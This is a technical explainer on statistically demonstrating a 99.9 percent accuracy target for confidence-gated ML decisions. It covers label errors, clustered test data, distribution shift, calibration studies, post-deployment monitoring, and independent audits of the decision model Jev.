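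Removing 27 badly written questions and correcting three answers in a 300-question sample from SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. In a similar sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average fell only from 10.1 to 5.2. About half of the apparent errors on GSM8K were genuine, so when a model's answer differs from the label, a tester can't blame the label without checking. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

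Vendrow and colleagues say that a model passes a benchmark only if it gets every question right, but the cleaned benchmarks are small. The largest has 274 questions, and a model that answers them all correctly could still have an error rate of up to 1.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A perfect score on any one of these benchmarks therefore can't support a 99.9 percent claim.

To find shared errors, the tester has to recheck a random sample of answers where the model and the label agree. Showing with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.05 percent of these answers are wrong takes 5,990 rechecks with no errors found, twice the size of the original test. Allowing for that 0.05 percent would also use up half of the 0.1 percent limit.

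It may be better to have two people label every test case independently and a third settle any differences. If each of the two gets a yes-or-no question wrong 0.5 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only one case in 40,000, which would be good enough for the zero-error test. But people often make the same mistakes on difficult cases, so both would be wrong more often than that. The labellers also shouldn't see the model's answer, because it could sway them.

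Even experts don't always agree on the right answer. Experts who reviewed the ImageNet labels initially agreed on 77 percent of the images and had to discuss the rest. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their questions with another research group's expert corrections and found one difference, where an expert had accidentally changed a right answer to a wrong one. One error in 100 is ten times the rate a 99.9 percent claim allows. If the right answer is partly a matter of opinion, as with a customer's mood, the designer may have to define more precisely what counts as right before a 99.9 percent claim means anything.

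### Similar cases count for less

The zero-error rule also assumes independent cases, but test sets often contain groups of similar ones, such as scans from one machine or consecutive frames of a video. If the head gets one case in a group wrong, it is more likely to get the others wrong too.

Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the sample that a study needs. For clusters of m cases, it is

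design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between errors within a cluster. When errors are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second case in the cluster is wrong if the first one is. With ten cases per cluster and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The head then needs about 16,500 accepted answers without an error instead of 2,995, drawn from about 1,650 clusters.

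This figure is cautious for a zero-error test. The number of correct answers needed depends on how the errors are spread among the clusters, and some patterns with the same correlation would require fewer. But the tester would rarely know the pattern in advance, because there are so few errors to estimate it from.

Large clusters can be a problem even if the correlation is small. With 1,000 video frames from each drive and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 11. A test with 30,000 frames from 30 drives would provide about as much evidence as 2,700 independent frames, slightly less than the zero-error test needs. It would also include only 30 combinations of road, weather and traffic.

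When labeling is the main expense, it is best to avoid clusters. If customers send similar numbers of tickets, the tester can label one accepted ticket from each of 2,995 customers instead of ten from each of 1,650. Drawing tickets at random from all traffic over a long period has much the same effect, because few will come from the same customer. Near-duplicates need particular care, since adding reworded copies of the same ticket can quickly enlarge a test set.

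### Confidence rounded to two decimals

No amount of test data can show that a threshold works if the system can't apply it. If a model rounds its confidence to two decimals, a threshold of 0.999 accepts only answers marked 1.00, which include everything from 0.995 upward. Even if the model is calibrated, some of these answers could have a five in a thousand chance of being wrong.

The first head in the previous section passed the test at a threshold of 0.998 but not at 0.995. If confidence were rounded to two decimals, the strictest available threshold would be 1.00, which accepts the same answers as 0.995 did before rounding. The head would then fail, even though its answers had not changed.

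Jev gets 25 in every thousand answers wrong at a confidence of 1.0, which rounding alone can't explain. If Jev were calibrated and its confidence were rounded to two decimals, at most 5 in a thousand of those answers would be wrong.

More decimals solve the problem if the model computes confidence precisely enough. A system can also store the probability of error, 1 minus the confidence, as long as it calculates this directly. Computers represent numbers close to zero much more finely than numbers close to 1, so 0.0010 and 0.0011 remain distinct even in a format that rounds 0.999 up to 1.

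### From one in a thousand to one in a billion

An error rate of one in a thousand is strict for a machine-learning model but modest for safety-critical equipment. The table shows how the zero-error test grows as the error limit gets stricter. It assumes one minute per label and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Error limit | Accepted answers without an error | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
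| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 25 working years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 25,000 working years |

A small team can directly test for an error rate of one in a thousand, even after allowing for some errors, several heads and double labelling. Testing for one in a million may be possible if the correct answer becomes known without manual labelling, for example because a payment either clears or bounces. Almost no system can be tested for an error rate of one in a billion.

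The same difficulty arose with conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester who ran one copy continuously would wait over a million years on average for the first failure, and running 10,000 copies at once would only shorten the average wait to 114 years.

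These figures concern failures over time, while the gate limits errors per answer. To convert between them, Butler and Finelli use the formula

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

where p is the probability of failure per input, K is the number of inputs per unit of time and t is the length of the mission. At ten inputs a second, their one-in-a-billion requirement for ten hours allows a failure probability of only about 3 in 10^15 per input. A system that acted on ten accepted answers a second and just met the 99.9 percent target would make 36 errors an hour. By Butler and Finelli's classification, any rate above one failure per thousand hours is low reliability.

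For this reason, a 99.9 percent gate can't by itself make a fast control system safe. Such a system needs other protection against individual errors, such as checking several successive images before it acts. But successive images are similar, so an error in one makes an error in the next more likely.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli with a different calculation. They began with no prior belief about how often a program fails and asked what a period without failures would show. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

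t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for t₀ hours without failing therefore has an even chance of failing within the next t₀ hours. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours of testing without failure. By the same formula, a head that has given 2,995 correct answers in a row has an even chance of getting the next 2,995 all correct. The system in the first section accepts 400,000 answers a day, so it accepts 2,995 in about 11 minutes.

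Other evidence can shorten a test only if it is strong. Littlewood and Strigini considered experience with similar products, good development methods and mathematical proofs, and concluded that none of these could make up a gap of several orders of magnitude. They also cite guidance for the British nuclear industry, under which safety analysts could never assume that software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

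Combining models is another unreliable way to reduce the test data needed, because the models may share errors. Suppose two models each have an error rate of 0.1 percent and the system acts only when they agree. Both would be wrong on only one case in a million if their errors were independent, but the second model adds no protection if they always make the same mistakes on the same cases. So 2,995 clean answers from each model don't establish a one-in-a-million error rate for the system.

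Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption on 27 separately written versions of one program. On average, the versions failed on 0.07 percent of a million inputs, close to the error rate the gate allows, but they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Models that share training data may well fail together too. Showing directly that two models are both wrong less than once in a million cases requires testing the pair on about three million.

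In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They say the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which made doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging answers more important. A decision model can answer three million test cases quickly, but if one label in 10,000 is wrong, a perfect model will appear to make 300 errors.

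## Why can a threshold stop holding after deployment?

The error bounds in the last two sections describe the population that the labelled cases came from. They apply to a system in use only if its future cases come from the same population, so that

P(correct | c ≥ t) in use = P(correct | c ≥ t) in the test

A larger test doesn't make this any more likely. The 5 percent chance of a wrong approval allows for an unlucky sample of cases, not for a change in the cases. Exchangeability, the weaker condition mentioned earlier, fails just as easily, because any change over time makes the order of the cases informative. Schmaltz (2025) notes in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* that real data often violate even this minimal assumption in ways that are hard to foresee.

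### How the cases change

Such a change is called distribution shift. In one kind, covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. Google Research's *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* gives examples such as camera lenses that become blurry, sensors that degrade and online topics that go in and out of fashion. It also mentions pneumonia detectors whose accuracy varied widely on chest X-rays from hospitals outside their training data.

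A shift can be just a change in the proportions of familiar kinds of input. In an example from the first section, rare cases with an error rate of 1 percent made up 5 percent of accepted answers, and the selective error rate was just under 0.1 percent. If the share of rare cases grows to 20 percent, the selective error rate rises to 0.24 percent, although the model is no worse at either kind of case.

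The meaning of the labels can also change, which researchers call concept drift. Suppose the company in the support-ticket example moves failed payouts from the billing team to a new payments team. The routing head keeps sending those tickets to billing with the same confidence as before. If those tickets make up 2 percent of its accepted answers, its selective error is now at least 2 percent. The inputs and confidences look the same as before, so someone has to check answers against the new rules to find the problem.

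A threshold can stop holding when the model version changes, even if the cases stay the same. The new version may give a confidence of 0.998 to different answers, and it can make more errors among the accepted answers even if it is more accurate overall. In a system with a shared network, retraining that network to improve the mood head also changes the routing head's inputs, so every head needs to be tested again. An operator who relies on an outside supplier should stay on the same model version where possible and test the next one before switching.

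People also adapt to the system. Customers who learn that the word "urgent" brings a reply the same day may start using it in every message. A fraudster can reword a refund request until the system accepts it, then reuse that wording repeatedly. If a system accepts 400,000 answers a day and just meets the target, 400 such requests a day would double its errors. A test on randomly chosen cases can't bound this error rate, because the fraudster picks cases that the system gets wrong.

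### When positive cases become rare

A change in base rates, or label shift, can make a threshold much less reliable even if the model handles each kind of case as well as before. For example, consider a detector that finds 66 percent of harmful emails (its recall) and whose alarms are correct 99 percent of the time (its precision) when half of all emails are harmful. These figures come from an email-security test described in the next section. The table shows the detector's results on 30,000 emails if only 1 percent are harmful.

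| | Half are harmful | 1 percent are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful emails | 15,000 | 300 |
| Harmful emails found | 9,900 | 198 |
| Harmless emails flagged | 100 | 198 |
| Precision | 99% | 50% |
| Accuracy on all emails | 82.7% | 99% |

The detector still finds 66 percent of harmful emails and still flags one harmless email in 150. But there are now 99 harmless emails for each harmful one, so half of the alarms are wrong. Overall accuracy also rises, so an operator who watches only that figure would conclude that the detector had improved.

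The same reasoning gives a correction for any calibrated confidence p. The odds of being correct are p / (1 − p), and by Bayes' theorem they change in proportion to the odds of the base rate:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

A confidence of 0.999 that an email is harmful means odds of 999 to 1. When the share of harmful emails falls from 50 to 1 percent, the base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/99. The odds that the email is harmful fall by the same factor, to 999/99, or about 10.1 to 1, which is a probability of 10.1/11.1 = 0.91. The error rate of alarms at this confidence therefore rises from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent.

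An alarm needs an original confidence of about 0.99999 to be 99.9 percent reliable after the change. By the zero-error rule from the previous section, demonstrating that level of reliability on the old mix of emails would take roughly 300,000 accepted alarms without an error. With emails in the new proportions, 2,995 error-free accepted alarms are enough, so the test set should have the same base rate as deployment.

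"Harmless" answers become more reliable, and one with an original confidence of 0.91 is now 99.9 percent likely to be correct. In other systems, the common answer becomes less reliable. Suppose 2 percent of customers normally ask for a refund, but 20 percent do after a failed delivery run. A "no refund" answer calibrated at 0.999 is then correct only about 98.8 percent of the time, so its error rate is about twelve times the permitted rate.

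The correction requires the new base rate, which the operator can estimate without labels. In the example, the share of emails that the detector flags falls from 33 percent to 1.32 percent. If the recall of 66 percent and the false-alarm rate of 0.667 percent still hold, the share of harmful emails is

(1.32 − 0.667) / (66 − 0.667) = 1.0 percent

This estimate is fragile when positives are rare. If the false-alarm rate has risen to 1 percent, the true share is only 0.5 percent. The odds correction also assumes that the number of harmful emails has changed but not what they look like, which is doubtful if the change comes from a new kind of attack.

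### Calibration on changed inputs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind the Google Research article, reports one of the first large comparisons of calibration under shift. The researchers distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity, and used only undistorted images to correct each model's confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across all the distorted versions of CIFAR-10. The first and last figures in each row are the 25th and 75th percentiles.

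| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling worked well on mild distortions and much less well on strong ones. The ensemble was more robust, and five networks were enough for most of the gain. Ovadia and colleagues also randomly replaced some of the descriptive features in a set of 37 million online advertisements. On this data, temperature scaling gave a median ECE of 0.113, worse than the 0.097 without correction.

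Shift can improve calibration in some newer image networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six networks on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. The three newest were underconfident on the original images. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so it brought their confidence and accuracy closer together. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

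Correcting the underconfidence removed this protection. For EVA, one of the newer networks, temperature scaling made the ECE 0.018 worse at the second-highest level of distortion and 0.034 worse at the highest. An operator who chooses the lowest threshold that passes on ordinary cases also compensates for underconfidence, and so loses the same safety margin.

That margin may not hold in other fields. When Hekler and colleagues adapted networks to photographs of skin lesions, calibration again got worse as distortions reduced accuracy, even for the newer designs. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training on vast numbers of similar images.

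In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) studied a design much like the support-ticket system. They took 16 fixed image networks and trained a small head for each task on satellite or aerial images. On two of the datasets, average ECE was 0.023 for networks pretrained on such images and 0.024 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Under simulated cloud at the third grade of severity, it rose to 0.44 and 0.25 respectively. The networks' ranking on clear images was a poor guide to their ranking under cloud, so a developer couldn't have picked the most robust one from the clear-image results.

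Deferral didn't help either, because under the heaviest cloud the models still accepted nearly every image, although their average accuracy had fallen to 15 percent. Thick cloud can hide the ground completely, so low accuracy is expected, but a useful confidence score would have made the system defer those images. Rabanser and Papernot likewise found that selective classifiers became confidently wrong under shift, including on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data.

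The damage from a shift also depends on the confidence score. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) compares seven scores for an ImageNet network, using an error measure for the most confident answers. With the highest softmax probability as the score, the error measure was 2.26 on ordinary images and 3.73 when images with changed inputs were added. With the best score, which uses the network's raw logits, it rose from 0.10 to 0.26. This is a reason to compare scores before accepting a poor result as the model's limit, though even the best score got worse by a factor of 2.6.

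None of these results are reported separately for answers with confidence above 0.999. They show calibration errors of several percentage points or more, while a 0.999 threshold requires calibration to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

For some inputs, every answer the model can give is wrong. A network trained to recognise ten digits has to choose a digit even when the image shows a letter. Ovadia and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested gave high confidence to answers about such images.

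They also trained classifiers to identify ten kinds of bacteria from DNA sequences, then mixed in sequences from 60 other kinds. On familiar bacteria, the classifiers were right about 80 percent of the time. On the mixture, answers with a confidence of 0.9 or higher were right less than 65 percent of the time, even with the best method. The test is fairly realistic because real samples can easily contain unknown bacteria, but that accuracy depends on the share of unfamiliar sequences in the mixture.

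Very few unanswerable questions are enough to make a threshold miss a 99.9 percent target. Every accepted answer to an unanswerable question is wrong, so if one in a thousand accepted answers is to such a question, those errors use up the entire allowance. Developers often remove odd cases when they prepare the data, and a test set that contains only answerable questions can't reveal the problem.

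### Remedies and what they assume

Reweighted calibration gives more weight to the test cases that resemble those in use. Suppose a head's test had 7,000 accepted answers, 90 percent from daytime images and 10 percent from night images, but the system now handles day and night images equally often. The developer can give each daytime case a weight of 5/9 and each night case a weight of 5, then calculate a weighted error rate. This assumes that the right answer to a given image hasn't changed and that the test set includes enough of every kind of image the system will receive.

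The weights don't add any evidence about the night images, and there are only 700 of those. By a standard formula, (Σw)² / Σw², the 7,000 weighted cases provide about as much information as 2,520 unweighted ones. That is fewer than the 2,995 needed even if the test finds no errors.

If the old and new cases hardly overlap, almost no old cases are similar enough to the new ones for reweighting to use. Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, studied search-and-rescue robots whose developers use simulated images before deployment in a real arena. A simple classifier could tell the simulated images from the real ones almost perfectly. Their reweighted conformal method always returned the full set of five classes (four kinds of terrain and a background class), so its output gave the robot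 no useful information. They attribute this to the terrain model's extreme confidences rather than the shift, but such a clean separation would make any reweighting doubtful.

A separate detector can defer unfamiliar inputs before the system applies the confidence threshold. This works only if those inputs look unusual in the features the detector measures. A letter given to a digit classifier may look unusual, but a change in base rates or in the meaning of labels leaves each input looking familiar.

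A simpler approach is to include some unfamiliar images when correcting the model's confidence. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks with real shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner. For single networks, adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set improved calibration under shift the most. Methods designed specifically for shift didn't necessarily do better than simple ones.

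Such gains often made calibration worse on ordinary cases. If the model becomes underconfident on those cases, a gate with a fixed threshold may only lose coverage. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles improved calibration on both ordinary and shifted cases, and that correcting each network before averaging worked better than correcting the average. Lehmann and colleagues found that neither ensembles nor temperature scaling could offset the damage from cloud, so the benefit of an ensemble may depend heavily on the kind of shift.

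Other methods are designed to correct calibration for a known shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an ECE above 55 percent for uncorrected ImageNet networks applied to sketches. Its method often reduced this to below 15 percent, but an average gap of 15 points between confidence and accuracy would still be 150 times the 0.1 percent error rate that the target allows.

Schmaltz's method, from the company Reexpress AI, compares each new case with the training examples. It replaces the softmax function with

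confidence in class i = (2 + q)^(d × z_i) / Σ_j (2 + q)^(d × z_j)

As before, z_i is the logit for class i. The method finds q by going through the training examples from nearest to farthest and counting how many in a row the model classified correctly and with the same label as the new answer. The value of d lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the distance to the nearest example grows.

Suppose a two-class model's logits differ by 6.9, which normally gives a confidence of 0.999, and the nearest training example has a different label, so q is 0. The confidence falls to 0.992 if the new case is closer to the training data than every calibration case is (d = 1), to about 0.92 at a typical distance (d around 0.5), and to 0.5 if it is farther away than all of them (d = 0).

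Schmaltz's definition of calibration is close to the gate's condition. It requires accepted answers to be at least as accurate as the threshold, and also requires this separately for each predicted class and each true class. But his experiments use a threshold of 0.95, which permits fifty times as many errors as 0.999. The first paper claims to solve the problem of robustness in neural networks, while a follow-up, *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025), claims only that the method is more robust to shift than softmax-based calibration methods.

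The comparison uses the network's internal representations, so it works only if inputs the network can't handle are also far from the training examples there. This may not hold. Lehmann and colleagues found that under cloud and other corruptions, the representations of networks pretrained on satellite and aerial images moved less than those of the other networks but lost just as much information about the task. A method that measures distance in such a network could then place a clouded image close to the training examples.

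### Recalibrating on recent labels

The most direct remedy is to label recent cases and use them to set the threshold again. This works for every kind of shift, including a change in what the labels mean, as long as the next cases resemble the recent ones. It can fail if, for example, a fraudster changes tactics every week.

Argüello Ron and colleagues show why old labels are a poor substitute for new ones. They fitted confidence corrections for two models on simulated images and tested them on real ones. For a terrain classifier, isotonic regression cut the ECE on real images from 0.403 to 0.071. For a model that outlines objects, temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.035 to 0.642. The second model labelled only 1 percent of the pixels in real images and was right on 98.5 percent of those, but the correction lowered its average confidence to around 0.34, so a gate would have accepted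 almost none of its answers. The study used one arena and 72 real test images, so it doesn't show which correction is safer in general, only that the result is hard to predict without real labels.

They also tested a conformal method that adjusts itself after each answer. With targets of 95, 90 and 80 percent, its prediction sets included the true class 95.7, 90.7 and 80.6 percent of the time. But the method needs the true label soon after each answer, and at the 95 percent target its sets contained 4.2 of the five classes on average, which is far too many for a robot that has to act on one.

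People review the deferred cases anyway, so operators have recent labels for them. Those labels are little help in judging accepted answers, which had higher confidence. If a shift makes the model confidently wrong, reviewers won't see the errors. Operators therefore have to reset the threshold with labels from a random sample that includes cases the system would accept.

### Monitoring the accepted answers

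The operator can also use such a sample to monitor the system, by regularly drawing questions at random from those whose answers were accepted and having people label them without seeing the model's answers. At a true error rate of 0.1 percent, reviewers who check 1,000 accepted answers find one error on average, but in 37 percent of reviews they find none. If the error rate doubles, they find two on average, and still find none in 14 percent of reviews.

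The operator therefore needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The table sets the alarm threshold at the lowest number of errors that keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5 percent when the true error rate is 0.1 percent.

| Answers reviewed | Errors that trigger an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a rate of 0.2% | Chance of detecting a rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 2% | 14% | 99% |
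| 3,000 | 7 | 3% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 9,000 | 15 | 4% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 20,000 | 29 | 3% | 97% | over 99.9% |

A review of 1,000 answers almost always detects a tenfold increase in the error rate but usually misses a doubling. Detecting a doubling four times out of five takes about 9,000 answers, or 90 days at 100 reviews a day. In that time, a system that accepts 400,000 answers a day would accept 72,000 wrong ones instead of 36,000.

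A running test that checks the count after every answer, with limits adjusted for the repeated checks, would need roughly 5,000 answers on average, which would still take seven weeks at 100 answers a day.

The operator can shorten the delay by reviewing more answers. At one minute each, 9,000 reviews take 150 hours. Doing that every day would add only 1.5 percent to the 10,000 hours a day that people in this example already spend on deferred cases. Daily reviews would produce a false alarm about every 24 days, and the operator could repeat the review before acting on an alarm. As with thresholds, each task head needs its own sample.

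Some warning signs appear within hours and can be detected without labels. The share of emails that the detector flagged fell from 33 to 1.3 percent when harmful emails became rare. The robot's object model labelled 6 percent of pixels in simulation but 1 percent in the real arena. Sudden changes in coverage, average confidence or the mix of answers are good reasons to start a larger review. But stable figures don't prove that the threshold still holds, because coverage stayed close to 100 percent under the heaviest cloud and wouldn't change if the company reorganised its support teams.

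An alarm is useful only if the operator can respond to it. Raising the threshold may not help if the most confident answers are the ones that have become wrong. The cautious response is to defer everything from the affected head until it passes a new test. In this example, that would send reviewers another 400,000 cases a day, or nearly 6,700 hours of work.

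## How close do current systems come to 99.9 percent?

Since September 2026, companies have offered models built for the kind of decision that a confidence gate controls. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines such a model by its interface. The caller sends a text or record with one or more questions and lists the possible answers to each. The model answers all the questions independently in one pass and returns a probability for every possible answer.

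TypeSafe's Jev, which entered early release on 15 September, offers three types of question. A Choice picks one of up to 255 named options, a Score places the text on a scale of described levels, and a Noul gives the probability that a statement is true. Each question serves the same function as a task head in the earlier examples, so each needs its own threshold and test.

### What TypeSafe claims

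TypeSafe's stated aim is calibration. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a page about a talk by the company's chief executive, Diogo Almeida, the training is meant to ensure that answers given a probability of 80 percent are correct about 80 percent of the time. The company calls its method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The name resembles that of RLCR, the published method described earlier, but TypeSafe hasn't disclosed the reward it uses, so outsiders can't tell how similar the methods are.

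Almeida argued in the talk that training on human preferences teaches a model to sound confident, because the reward model, which scores answers during that training, can easily detect and penalise visible doubt. AI Engineer notes that he gave no reliability results, and Tang and Zheng add that TypeSafe publishes no results on public benchmarks. TypeSafe's own evaluations compare Jev's answers with the average answer of two frontier models, so a mistake that all three make would count as correct.

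According to *How Does Jev Handle Governance and Human Review?*, a blog post by the software company PromptQL, TypeSafe suggests starting with automatic action above 0.9 and human review below 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 is far below 0.999, but most of the published evidence is for 0.9.

### An independent audit of Jev

For *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) asked Jev 6,020 multiple-choice questions on 19 and 20 September. The questions came from ten collections on biology, chemistry and computer security. TypeSafe provided access to the model but had no part in the study.

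Jev got 67.3 percent of the questions right, with an overall expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034. ECE on individual collections ranged from 0.033 to 0.193. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares also measured the error rate among answers with a probability of at least 0.9. The table shows five of the ten collections. The error counts, and the number of answers in the last two rows, are calculated from the published rates and intervals.

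| Collection | Answers at 0.9 or above | Share of the collection | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (biology) | 848 | 67% | 33 | 3.9% | 3–5% |
| WMDP-Cyber (computer security) | 550 | 28% | 41 | 7.5% | 6–10% |
| LitQA2 (research literature) | 21 | 11% | 8 | 38.1% | 21–59% |
| CloningScenarios (laboratory planning) | 2 | 6% | 1 | 50% | 9–91% |
| SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences) | about 75 | about 12% | 0 | 0% | 0–5% |

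A threshold of 0.9 is too low to test a 99.9 percent target. A perfectly calibrated model could be wrong on up to 10 percent of the answers that meet this threshold, so the error rates on the two large collections are compatible with good calibration, though they are 39 and 75 times the 0.1 percent that the target allows. The LitQA2 rate clearly indicates overconfidence, even with only 21 answers, because its whole interval lies above 10 percent.

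SeqQA is the only collection without an error, but about 75 answers are too few to show that Jev meets the target there. Even with all of them correct, the true error rate could be as high as 4 percent at 95 percent confidence. Showing 99.9 percent accuracy at the same confidence would take 2,995 accepted answers without an error, about forty times as many.

The audit doesn't give a separate error rate for answers at 1.00 confidence, which would be more informative about a strict gate. In the Verne test described in the first section, 2.5 percent of such answers about banking messages were wrong.

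### Probabilities with two decimals

Jev reports its probabilities to two decimals, so only answers marked 1.00 can pass a threshold of 0.999. This is the rounding problem described earlier.

The lower end of the scale may cause a similar problem. Tang and Zheng report that the lowest value in 2.4 million answers was 0.01. If a yes-or-no question never gets a probability below 0.01, "no" never has a confidence above 0.99, and a gate at 0.999 would defer every "no". But Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares saw 101 distinct values, which must include zero on a two-decimal scale, so the lower limit may apply only to some types of question.

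This limit is specific to one product. Snowflake has its own decision model in private preview, and a sample response shows probabilities with more than fifteen decimals. An operator could at least set a threshold of 0.999 with that model, although the extra digits are no evidence that it is accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

### The misread confidence field

Besides the probabilities, Jev returns a number labelled "confidence" for Choice and Score questions. It is easy to read this as the probability that the answer is correct. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares compared it with several formulas and found that one matched 97.9 percent of their records to within 0.015:

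confidence field = (p − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Here p is the highest probability and n is the number of options. The formula rescales p so that a pure guess gets 0 and complete certainty gets 1. If Jev splits the probability evenly between two of four options, p is 0.5 but the field shows 0.33. Snowflake's sample response fits the same formula, with a probability of 0.954 and a confidence of 0.931 for a question with three options.

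Jev's ECE in the audit rises from 0.034 to 0.091 when it is calculated from this field instead of the probability. A tester who confused the two would report much worse calibration than Jev has. The mistake also changes what a threshold means. A threshold of 0.9 on the field requires a probability of 0.95 with two options, 0.925 with four and 0.908 with twelve, so the same setting is stricter for a yes-or-no Choice than for one that picks among twelve teams.

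Mistaking the field for the probability mostly reduces a gate's coverage. The field is never higher than the probability, so an operator who confuses the two defers too many answers. The mistake does no harm if the operator chooses the threshold from labelled cases and the number of options stays the same, because the field then ranks answers in the same order as the probability. It also can't explain the errors at 1.0 in Verne's test, since the two numbers are equal there.

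### When the order of the options changes the answer

Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares then asked the same questions with the options in four different orders. The answer changed with the order for 37.4 percent of the questions on WMDP-Cyber and 10.6 percent on WMDP-Bio. Overall accuracy varied by just 0.8 points on WMDP-Cyber and 1.3 on WMDP-Bio, so a test that measures only accuracy would miss the effect.

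Some of this was ordinary variation between runs. Four identical requests produced differing answers on 9.2 percent of the WMDP-Cyber questions and 2.4 percent of the WMDP-Bio questions. The order of the options accounts for the rest. Jev chose the first option too often, but only when its confidence was low. Below a probability of 0.5, it chose the first option 42.5 percent of the time, although that option was correct only 21.8 percent of the time. At 0.9 or above, this bias disappeared.

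That is reassuring for a strict gate, because the position effect seems concentrated among answers the gate would defer anyway, but the audit doesn't report how often answers at 0.9 or above changed with the order. In a much smaller test, Snowflake's *Choosing the Right Jev-Class Model for Your SQL Pipeline* reversed or shuffled the labels for 60 banking messages, and none of Jev's answers changed. With only 60 messages, the overall rate of change could still be as high as about 5 percent.

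When the answer options on WMDP-Cyber were reordered, 62.5 percent of the answers that Jev changed were wrong, compared with 21.3 percent of those that stayed the same. Some difference arises automatically, because each question has one right answer and several wrong ones. A simulated model with the same accuracy and no preference for any position showed an even larger difference. Accepting only the answers that Jev gives under every order may still be worthwhile, but the audit doesn't show that this check detects anything beyond the automatic effect.

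Averaging the probabilities over the four orders raised accuracy on WMDP-Cyber from 63.3 to 67.1 percent. Averaging only for the least confident 40 percent of questions raised it to 67.0 percent, with an average of 2.2 requests per question instead of four. This could improve the first attempt at a deferred case before it goes to a person.

### Larger tests of Jev

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* reports an ECE of 0.028 over 279,925 Choice answers from 22 datasets, far more answers than the audit covered. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, meaning its average probability was higher than its accuracy. ECE was highest, at 0.279, on a set of short messages labelled by emotion.

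The benchmark also measured accuracy on the most confident half of the answers. On Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties, 98.7 percent of these answers were correct. The figure was 98.1 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 96.3 percent on classifying banking messages by intent, with 77 possible intents. The lowest of the three error rates, 1.3 percent, is thirteen times the 0.1 percent limit.

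On the easiest task, naming the language of a text, Jev was right on 99.6 percent of 10,000 texts without deferring any. That is about 40 errors, while the target allows 10. Deferring some of the less certain answers could well bring the error rate below 0.1 percent. The tester would have to recheck the labels first, though, because a few dozen wrong labels could account for all of Jev's apparent errors.

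One result reaches 99.9 percent. In the benchmark, Jev played 5,000 hands of blackjack, deciding whether to take another card. The best move follows exactly from the visible cards, so there are no label errors. Jev gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 3,167 moves, about 42 percent of the total, and 99.9 percent of those were right. That figure is rounded, so the number of errors was between two and four.

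Even this result doesn't demonstrate 99.9 percent accuracy. With 3,167 accepted answers, showing at 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.1 percent would require zero errors. Two to four errors put the upper bound on the error rate between 0.2 and 0.3 percent. The moves are also far from independent, since there are only a few hundred combinations of the player's total and the dealer's card. If Jev plays one combination correctly, it will probably play it correctly every time.

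The result also doesn't carry over to other games. In FrozenLake, where a player crosses slippery ice and may slide sideways, Jev's highest probability averaged 0.70 when it chose the best move and 0.69 when it didn't, so no threshold could usefully separate the best moves from the others. FrozenLake requires Jev to work out where each move might lead, whereas in Blackjack it can tell the right move directly from the cards.

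Jev overestimated the probability of "yes" when asked many yes-or-no questions at once about labels that mostly don't apply, such as 28 possible emotions in one comment. Its average probability of "yes" was 0.209, but "yes" was right only 4.1 percent of the time. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it can't take into account that usually only one or two labels apply.

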